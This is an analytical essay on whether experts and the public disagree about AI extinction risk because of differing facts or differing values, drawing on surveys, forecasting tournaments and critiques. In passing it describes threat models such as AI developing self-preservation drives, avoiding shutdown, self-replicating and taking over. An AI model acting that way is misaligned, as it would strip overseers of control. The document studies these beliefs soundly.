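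Even deciding which threats count as existential involves a moral judgment. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom for setting the threshold so high that no large-scale violence, past or present, meets it. Under his definition, an attack that threatens to destroy an entire people is not an existential threat as long as humanity can recover.

### Gebru and Torres's critique of the ideas behind AI safety

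The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres have made the best-known case that the values behind concern about extinction are the problem. They use the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of seven movements. Transhumanists aim to enhance human beings through technology. Extropians and cosmists look forward to new kinds of minds spreading through space, and singularitarians expect people to create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists belong to a community, founded by Yudkowsky, that tries to improve people's reasoning. The last two movements are effective altruism and longtermism.

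Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises Gebru and Torres's argument. They trace all seven movements back to transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists first developed, and find similar discriminatory attitudes today, including a preoccupation with IQ. They also describe hopes of an AI paradise and fears of an AI apocalypse as "two sides of the same coin", because people who warn of extinction often want to build AGI once it is safe. They argue that billionaires such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman have helped make AGI a central goal of the industry. In their view, pursuing that goal harms workers, users and the environment, and talk of existential risk lets companies present themselves as guardians of humanity's future while avoiding responsibility for those harms.

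Much of the critique concerns motives. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces the paper as an explanation of how AGI became such a dominant goal. A movement's origins can be a good reason to be wary of its leaders, but those origins are not evidence of whether a superintelligence would be controllable. The critique also includes one important factual claim, which is in the abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, that nobody can properly test a system like AGI for safety because it has no defined purpose to test it against. If so, that is a reason to worry about the general-purpose chatbots people already use, and an even stronger reason to worry about a more powerful successor.

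Brennan's main reply is that people can hold some of the beliefs in the bundle without holding the others. An effective altruist may fear advanced AI without accepting transhumanism. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will cause deaths, yet Gebru and Torres put both men in the same bundle. Brennan grants that the two share assumptions that outsiders may find strange, such as that intelligent machines should one day spread across the stars, and that the acronym helps explain those assumptions, but people can share the premises of a debate without sharing an ideology.

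Brennan also denies that longtermists sacrifice people alive today for a distant paradise, since big effective altruist funders pay for both kinds of work. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who want a left-wing futurism, more bluntly titled their reply "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", according to Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025).

Bristow and colleagues suggest separating the general idea of AI safety from particular versions of it. Gebru and Torres attack the ideas of one version, which has its own view of AGI's place in history, and researchers could develop others. Many people already seem to hold a different version without realizing it. In the ABC News poll of October 2026, a third of American adults saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, and few of them can be transhumanists. The critique may well describe the founders of AI safety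 better than it describes most people who fear extinction.

Torres's writing shows how factual and moral views can change separately. In the 2023 Truthdig article, Torres wrote that human extinction would matter but that nobody had given a plausible account of how AI could kill everyone. Torres also rejected the argument that even a tiny probability is enough when the stakes are high, since by that logic a warning that your next sneeze will destroy the universe would be a reason never to sneeze.

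By the time Torres reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, the factual gap had narrowed. Torres now agreed with them that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone, though Torres didn't think anyone was close to building one. The moral gap was as wide as ever. Torres accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of caring about humanity mainly as a step towards "posthuman" successors, and quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create godlike beings who care about each other. (Yudkowsky added that this is not the choice people face.)

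Yudkowsky, Soares and Torres have very different values, but they agree that companies should stop trying to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt until researchers have learned to control it, while Torres wants a permanent ban, partly because Torres thinks control is impossible. Part of their disagreement about policy therefore depends on the factual question of whether superintelligence can be controlled.

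### Why the two kinds of difference are hard to separate

Bristow and colleagues think that the AI ethics and AI safety communities disagree about both facts and values. In their view, one root difference is how likely each community thinks out-of-control AI is. People in AI safety generally think that, if the technology keeps developing, someone will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while people in AI ethics think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible or zero. Bristow and colleagues trace other disputes to this one, including those over urgency, funding and how strict regulation should be.

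They also find that AI safety has mainly utilitarian values and aims to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, while AI ethics gives priority to people who already bear most of society's burdens. They suggest that differences in background and privilege may explain some of this contrast. This is plausible, but it is based on their reading of the debate rather than a survey, so we can't use it to determine how much each difference contributes to the disagreement.

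Values can also affect how likely people think extinction is, by influencing whom they trust. Suppose two people give extinction a 1 percent chance, and then the head of an AI company warns about it. One thinks such a warning is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, so her odds rise from 1:99 to 5:99, or about 4.8 percent. The other distrusts corporations and thinks the company would issue the warning whether or not the danger is real, because it makes the product sound powerful and attracts investors, so he stays at 1 percent.

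The influence can also run the other way. Bristow and colleagues note that how likely people think rogue AI is affects whether they assume that those who warn about it are acting in good faith. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will look for another motive, such as money or ideology, and will trust the next warning even less after finding one.

People on both sides have incentives to believe what they do. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, admits that readers have "every incentive to disbelieve" a book that predicts their deaths, but notes that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010. People who have built careers on preventing extinction also have an incentive to keep believing the risk is real.

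People with very different politics sometimes raise the same factual objection. Torres wants an end to economic growth, while *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, objects to outlawing AI progress. Both reply that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Shared values are unlikely to explain this agreement, but Torres and the reviewer each have their own reasons to dislike the people making the claims, so values may still have played a part.

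### Beliefs that raise both concerns, or only one

Some beliefs are reasons to worry about both present-day harms and existential risk from AI. Someone who distrusts technology companies will expect them to release biased products and to take reckless risks with more powerful systems. The belief that AI is hard to control has a similar effect, because a developer who can't stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice may not be able to stop a superintelligence from doing worse.

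The belief that AI's abilities are exaggerated makes extinction seem less likely, since a system that merely predicts text won't take over the world. But it doesn't reduce concern about present harms and can even increase it, because an unreliable system does more damage when hospitals and courts believe exaggerated claims about it.

These beliefs could explain why the two concerns correlate in the public but seem to separate among specialists. Let T be a person's distrust of companies and of their ability to control AI, and let H be how much that person thinks AI's powers are exaggerated. For illustration, suppose that concern about present harms equals T + H/2, that concern about extinction equals T − H, and that T and H are unrelated. If T has a standard deviation of 2 and H has a standard deviation of 1, the two concerns correlate at about 0.76. If we swap the standard deviations, so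 that people differ more about what AI can do than about whom to trust, the correlation is about −0.32, even though the beliefs affect each person in the same way in both populations.

Some evidence suggests that specialists are more like the second population. Bristow and colleagues write that both communities think technology companies usually don't take ethics and responsibility seriously. A belief that nearly everyone in a group shares can't explain why some members worry more than others, so it can't make their concerns correlate. Specialists disagree much more about what AI can do, as the NLP Community Metasurvey and the University College London survey both found.

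Most members of the public have probably thought less about what future systems will be able to do, so their answers may depend more on general trust. That would help produce the general concern factor found among ordinary Americans. This is a guess, since none of these surveys measured both beliefs in both groups.

Specialists also have to choose what to work on. Someone equally worried about bias and extinction can say so in a poll, but will probably write a thesis on only one of them. Afterwards, they will know far more about that subject and have colleagues who share their concern about it.

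### Existential risk that accumulates from smaller harms

All the calculations above treat extinction and present harms as separate outcomes. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that present harms can lead to existential catastrophe. In the usual account, which Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk, a single abrupt event causes the catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In the accumulative account, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

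Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imaginary scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and hackers use internet-connected household devices as weapons. Governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Financial markets collapse, riots follow, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't cooperate to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

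The order of events matters because a society might have survived the same blackout twenty years earlier. Suppose a society's ability to absorb shocks starts at 100, and surviving the blackout requires 60. If AI wears away 5 points a year and repairs restore only 4, the society could survive the blackout at any time in the next 40 years, but not after that. If repairs restore all 5, it could survive the blackout at any time. The factual question here is whether institutions can repair the damage as fast as AI causes it, not whether anyone will build a superintelligence.

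Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies to this objection that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This is a good reason to expect a crisis to spread quickly, but a weaker reason to expect a permanent collapse, since the world recovered from the pandemic and the same connections allowed countries to share vaccines and knowledge. Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting effects. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring and simulations, but this leaves the probability of such a collapse unknown.

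Still, Kasirzadeh's account lets people hold both concerns for the same reason. Geoffrey Hinton has said that his worries "are different" from Gebru's, which he didn't consider existentially serious. On Kasirzadeh's account that contrast is too sharp, because someone who fights disinformation or mass surveillance may also be reducing existential risk. But Kasirzadeh accepts that some social harms have no existential implications. The scenario assumes AI that can replace much of the workforce and help design pathogens, so people who think AI's powers are exaggerated will find parts of it hard to believe too.

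It can also be hard to infer people's values from the work they prioritise. Two researchers might both spend their careers on surveillance, one to protect the people being watched and the other because she fears the collapse of civilisation. Nobody could tell from their publications which researcher had which motive.

### What each reading predicts

If people who put extinction first and people who put present harms first disagree mainly about facts, we should expect a different pattern of answers from them than if they disagree mainly about values.

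| Evidence | Mainly about facts | Mainly about values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The two groups' credences in extinction | Far apart | Close together |
| Their priorities when both assume the same probability | Similar | Still different |
| The link between longtermism and priorities, among people with equal credences | Weak | Strong |
| Priorities after new evidence changes someone's credence | Change too | Mostly stay the same |

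The first comparison is the easiest to make but the least conclusive. Widely different probability estimates fit a disagreement about facts, but they would also appear if people's values determined which evidence they trusted. In that case, we would expect people whose arguments failed to look for new ones rather than change their estimates.

Asking both groups to assume the same probability avoids this problem, but one probability isn't enough. In the example of the two projects, donors with different values agreed at 5 percent and could disagree at 0.1 percent. It would be better to ask people what they would put first at a range of probabilities, from one in a million to one in ten, and note where each person switches from present harms to extinction. The two people at the start, who thought AI's present harms were as bad as a million deaths, would both switch at one in 8,000, however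 strongly they disagreed about the actual risk. A longtermist might switch at a far lower probability, and someone who puts existing injustice first might never switch.

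## What experts who disagree about existential risk turn out to disagree on

A survey, a forecasting project and a joint essay have each looked at what divides experts on existential risk. All three point to factual disputes, above all over whether people can keep control of advanced AI, but none measured moral values well enough to rule out a role for them. Nobody appears to have asked AI experts at what probability of extinction they would change their priorities.

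### AI as a tool or as an agent

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and about 10 percent replied. The others emailed included doctoral students, LinkedIn contacts and AI safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge.

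Field based nine statements on objections raised in 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers, and respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field then looked for pairs of beliefs with a statistically significant correlation of at least 0.25. Experts who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. Other experts expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and tended to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field calls these two worldviews "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

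The answers also varied with whether and when experts wanted AGI. Those who wanted it soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted anyone to build it.

These are clusters of beliefs, though, and the experts themselves may not fall into two camps. At a correlation of 0.25, an expert who holds one belief more strongly than average would hold the other more strongly than average only about 58 percent of the time, so many experts must hold a mixture of the two views.

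Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42 percent agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, so at least 19 percent must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, because the statement about researchers doesn't mention AGI or extinction. Someone could agree with it because today's models might help a terrorist design a weapon. Agreement with that statement is therefore a poor measure of concern about existential risk.

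None of the nine statements was about bias, job loss or any other present-day harm, so the survey can't show whether the sceptics worry about those instead. Comments from a few of them suggest they do. When asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent said the most pressing current risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another objected to the focus on rogue AI over "slow structural harms to society that accumulate", such as fake news and inequality, a view close to Kasirzadeh's accumulative account of existential risk.

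The only statement with a clear moral element was that some AIs, now or in the future, may be moral patients, meaning beings whose welfare matters for its own sake. Fifty-seven percent agreed, and the experts' answers hardly correlated with their other beliefs. But the statement combines a moral question with a factual one about what AIs might be able to feel, and it doesn't concern future generations or priority for the worst off. An expert's answer is therefore very weak evidence of whether moral values explain their view of extinction.

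### Unfamiliarity or selection

Field also asked how well respondents knew four concepts from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the argument that staying switched on helps a system pursue almost any goal. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The better people knew it, the less likely they were to call catastrophic risks overstated (r = -0.23). Similarly, only 15 percent of those who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, thought that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

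Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. But the correlation between scepticism and unfamiliarity is weak, and selection could explain much of it. People who find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it, and some become safety researchers, who have to know the vocabulary.

Even a few such researchers could produce most of the correlation. The average ratings that Field reports for safety researchers are all whole numbers of sevenths, so they seem to come from just seven people, about 8 percent of those who gave their occupation. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, the seven scored about 1.7 points lower than everyone else. Suppose they rated their familiarity with instrumental convergence 2 points higher, and that the standard deviations of the two answers were 1.3 for familiarity and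 1.19 for the statement. The difference between the seven and everyone else would then contribute this much to the correlation:

−(0.08 × 0.92 × 2 × 1.7) / (1.3 × 1.19) ≈ −0.16

That is more than two thirds of the total, even though familiarity might not have affected anyone's concern. Field could check this by leaving out the safety researchers.

An experiment within the survey tests cause and effect more directly. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents became slightly more concerned afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the quarter of a point that Hoes and Gilardi found with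 thousands of participants. A few minutes of reading is also a weak test of how knowing the field would affect concern.

The survey of the audience at Nate Soares's talk at Harvard gives mixed evidence on whether unfamiliarity with the arguments causes low concern. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, people who had heard little about the subject gave similar estimates to everyone else before the talk, which is not what we would expect if it did. But people who were both unfamiliar and unconcerned probably didn't come. Interested newcomers raised their estimates most after the talk, so learning the arguments does seem to increase their concern. It is less clear whether it would do the same for sceptical AI researchers, especially since AI Impacts found in 2023 that the median estimate was no lower among researchers who had hardly thought about the subject.

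### Eight weeks of argument between forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more demanding test in April and May 2023, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. It brought together 22 people with very different estimates of the risk. In an earlier tournament, the 11 sceptics had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1 percent. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events over a year or two. The remaining 11 were AI safety researchers and other specialists whom the institute expected to give a figure above 10 percent. The institute found them partly through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

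The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The sceptics first read arguments for taking existential risk seriously. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other side. Each was asked to summarise the other's views, and the two looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. Participants also debated on an online forum. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

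By the end, both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, but they had barely changed their own views. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. That fall was partly due to the news, as three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had started to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

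This is fairly strong evidence that ignorance of the arguments did not explain these sceptics' low estimates. It is weaker evidence about sceptics in general, because the institute chose people who had already stayed sceptical through one long tournament.

The definition of an existential catastrophe was also narrow. It covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, but not a permanent dictatorship or an AI takeover that left most people alive. A broader definition might have brought the groups closer, but a large gap would probably have remained. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the groups' median answers were 1 and 32 percent.

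### The cruxes and where they stand in 2026

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, and the institute turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which will be settled by 2030. A good crux is reasonably likely to happen and would change someone's estimate a lot. For example, take a person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent and gives some event a 20 percent chance. If the event would lower their estimate to 6.2 percent, its absence must raise the estimate to 29.7 percent, because the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, have to average out to what the person believes now:

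0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25

For at least half of the concerned participants, the best question was at least about this informative. The table shows the median forecasts for five of the strongest cruxes.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens (concerned / sceptics) | Chance of catastrophe if it does (concerned / sceptics) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |
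| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% |
| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.10% |

The question that would do most to bring the two sides together was whether evaluators would find that AI can replicate itself. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, about 5 percent. The sceptics said they would raise their risk estimates tenfold after such a finding, but they thought it very unlikely.

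Sceptics cannot expect to change their minds much without contradicting themselves. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can see at most a 10 percent chance of ever raising that estimate to 1 percent, because 10 percent of 1 percent is 0.1 percent. A small expected change therefore doesn't show that someone is closed-minded. More worryingly, the most informative question for each group was whether people like its own members would change their minds, and the sceptics wouldn't have changed their estimate at all if alignment researchers had become less worried.

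Most of these cruxes remain open in October 2026 because their deadline is more than three years away. None of the major powers has declared war on another. Soares, one of the five alignment researchers, was still arguing publicly in March 2026 that superhuman AI threatens humanity with extinction. The self-replication question requires evaluators to conclude that AI systems can do all three things outside the laboratory, and no evaluator seems to have announced that conclusion. An AI agent escaping from a test environment would not be enough by itself.

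AI's mathematical abilities have improved faster than either side expected. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Systems reached that standard in 2025. This doesn't settle the dispute about extinction, because the sceptics had said that even AI solving novel maths problems would hardly change their estimates. Their median estimate was 0.12 percent if that happened and 0.10 percent if it did not. Faster economic growth in the United States was not a crux for either group.

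### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups disagreed much less about the long run. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years at 30 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 40 percent. Severe harm included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a steep fall in well-being. Both groups also thought AI would very likely outperform people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100 (90 percent for sceptics and 88 percent for the concerned). But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

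How much this remaining disagreement matters depends partly on values. Someone who cares equally about people in every century would see 30 and 40 percent as nearly the same, while the difference between danger in 20 years and danger in 400 matters a great deal to someone who cares only about people alive today.

The institute considered four explanations for the disagreement: poor engagement with the other side, different expectations up to 2030, different expectations after 2030, and different worldviews. It did not test whether values influenced the forecasts, and even the differences in worldview were mostly about facts and evidence. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group put more weight on such arguments, and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent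 ones. The institute also suggested studying whether personality contributes to the disagreement, since the sceptics seemed more conscientious.

Some of the comments hint at shared values. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying. For these two, a much lower estimate did not mean a much lower priority. But the institute did not ask everyone how they would rank extinction against bias or job loss, so we can't tell how common this attitude was.

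### What the authors of rival forecasts share

In April 2025, two widely read publications predicted very different futures. *AI 2027* described AI taking over AI research and soon becoming superintelligent. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argued that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Narayanan is the Princeton computer scientist who had dropped the distraction argument but still doubted that extinction was an urgent priority.

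That November, people from both sides set out what they agreed on in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025). They define "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They disagree mainly about whether and how it will arrive.

| Question | Authors of *AI 2027* | Authors of *AI as Normal Technology* |
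| --- | --- | --- |
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Probably within a decade, with individual median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not soon, because building it requires slow feedback from the real world |
| What happens once AI automates AI research? | Progress accelerates dramatically | Other bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, limit progress |
| What do high test scores show? | Some are important evidence that AI will soon automate AI research | Little about real jobs, many of which people will still do better for at least 50 years |
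| Can safeguards contain strong AGI if its goals conflict with ours? | No, they will probably fail as AI becomes superhuman | Controls other than alignment will help manage the effects |

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, considers the disagreement over AI improving itself the most important of these. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group calls it "paradigmatic" and expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years.

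Despite these disputes, the authors agree on many policies. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to evaluate AI systems during and after training, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. They think governments need more technical expertise and should watch for rapid AI progress made in secret. They also agree that alignment is unsolved, that today's AIs should not control critical systems, and that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good.

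Many of these policies make sense under either forecast. An audit could catch a biased product as well as a dangerous one, so people can support audits without agreeing on which problem is worse. The essay is also a negotiated statement by people looking for common ground, so it emphasises what they share over policies that might divide them.

Most informatively, Kapoor and Narayanan agree that if developers did build and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the result would not be normal at all. When both sides assume the same facts, they describe the world similarly, as we would expect if their disagreement is mainly factual. However, they don't say what they would prioritize in that case, and the essay doesn't compare extinction with bias or discuss moral values.

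Like the forecasters, the project's members struggled to find disagreements that the next few years could settle. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, some of the authors looked for strongly held differences about the near term and found none. If the real dispute is about what happens after that, both sides could watch the same events for years without changing their minds.

Kapoor and Narayanan have become more interested in longer-term questions. Their newsletter used to cover AI's present and near-term effects, but when they renamed it AI as Normal Technology, after their essay, they said they were shifting away from that subject. This shift need not mean that their values or forecasts have changed.

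### Values in the arguments experts give

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison of facts and values. It analyses what guests said about AI's risks on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and 2026, using language models to break each argument into premises and sort these into five types. The latest version, from September 2026, compares optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to find root disagreements, those that would remain even if the two speakers settled their other differences.

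| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causes and effects | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The remaining disagreements were about definitions. Speakers therefore disagreed mostly about how AI will develop and what effects it will have. They disagreed about values less than we would expect from how often values came up.

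Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, considers the catastrophic risks overstated, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether many well-behaved AIs could contain the damage from a bad one.

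People often don't state their values, but Koçak and colleagues reply that their method also infers unstated premises, and that it inferred 42.5 percent of the premises about values. This helps, but the language models can only infer the values an argument seems to need, which may not be the ones that led the speaker to accept it. Human coders checked the extracted arguments for 30 speakers.

They also argue that participants in a months-long adversarial collaboration had ample opportunity to voice unstated values, yet their disagreements turned out not to be moral. This is weak support, because Rosenberg and colleagues designed the project to find cruxes about future events, and people who spend eight weeks looking for forecasting questions are unlikely to discover that they disagree about moral questions such as justice.

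The study's choice of debate matters even more. Hardly anyone thinks extinction would be good, so people who argue about whether it will happen have little reason to disagree about values. Values matter more when people have to compare extinction with biased policing or lost benefits, but the study did not compare arguments about different risks. Its results explain why some experts fear extinction and others do not, but explain much less about why someone who fears both extinction and bias would put one of them first.

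The study found a similar pattern for job loss, where values made up only 6.7 percent of root disagreements and forecasts nearly half. But values can still determine what people want done. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and investor Ray Dalio both expected automation to eliminate jobs, but they disagreed about whether the gains would spread widely and whether a change that benefits people on average calls for urgent help for those it harms.

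### Surveys of moral views and AI risk beliefs

To test whether values predict concern about extinction, researchers have to measure both in the same people. Anthis and colleagues came close in 2023, when they asked Americans how much moral concern people should show for various kinds of AI and also asked about human extinction. Comparing each person's answers on the two topics would show whether people with wider moral concern worry more about extinction. But concern for AIs is not the same as concern for future generations, and someone might care about AIs' welfare because they don't see AIs as a threat.

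The survey of sixteen AI concerns compared worry about superintelligence with spirituality and conservatism, but neither trait shows whether someone is a longtermist or prioritizes the worst off.

No published survey seems to have tested whether either of those moral views predicts how likely people think extinction is, or how they rank it against present-day harms. Field's survey could easily have included a statement about how much future generations matter, another about priority for the worst off, and a question about which risks deserve attention first. But it would have needed about 200 respondents, nearly twice as many as it had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2.
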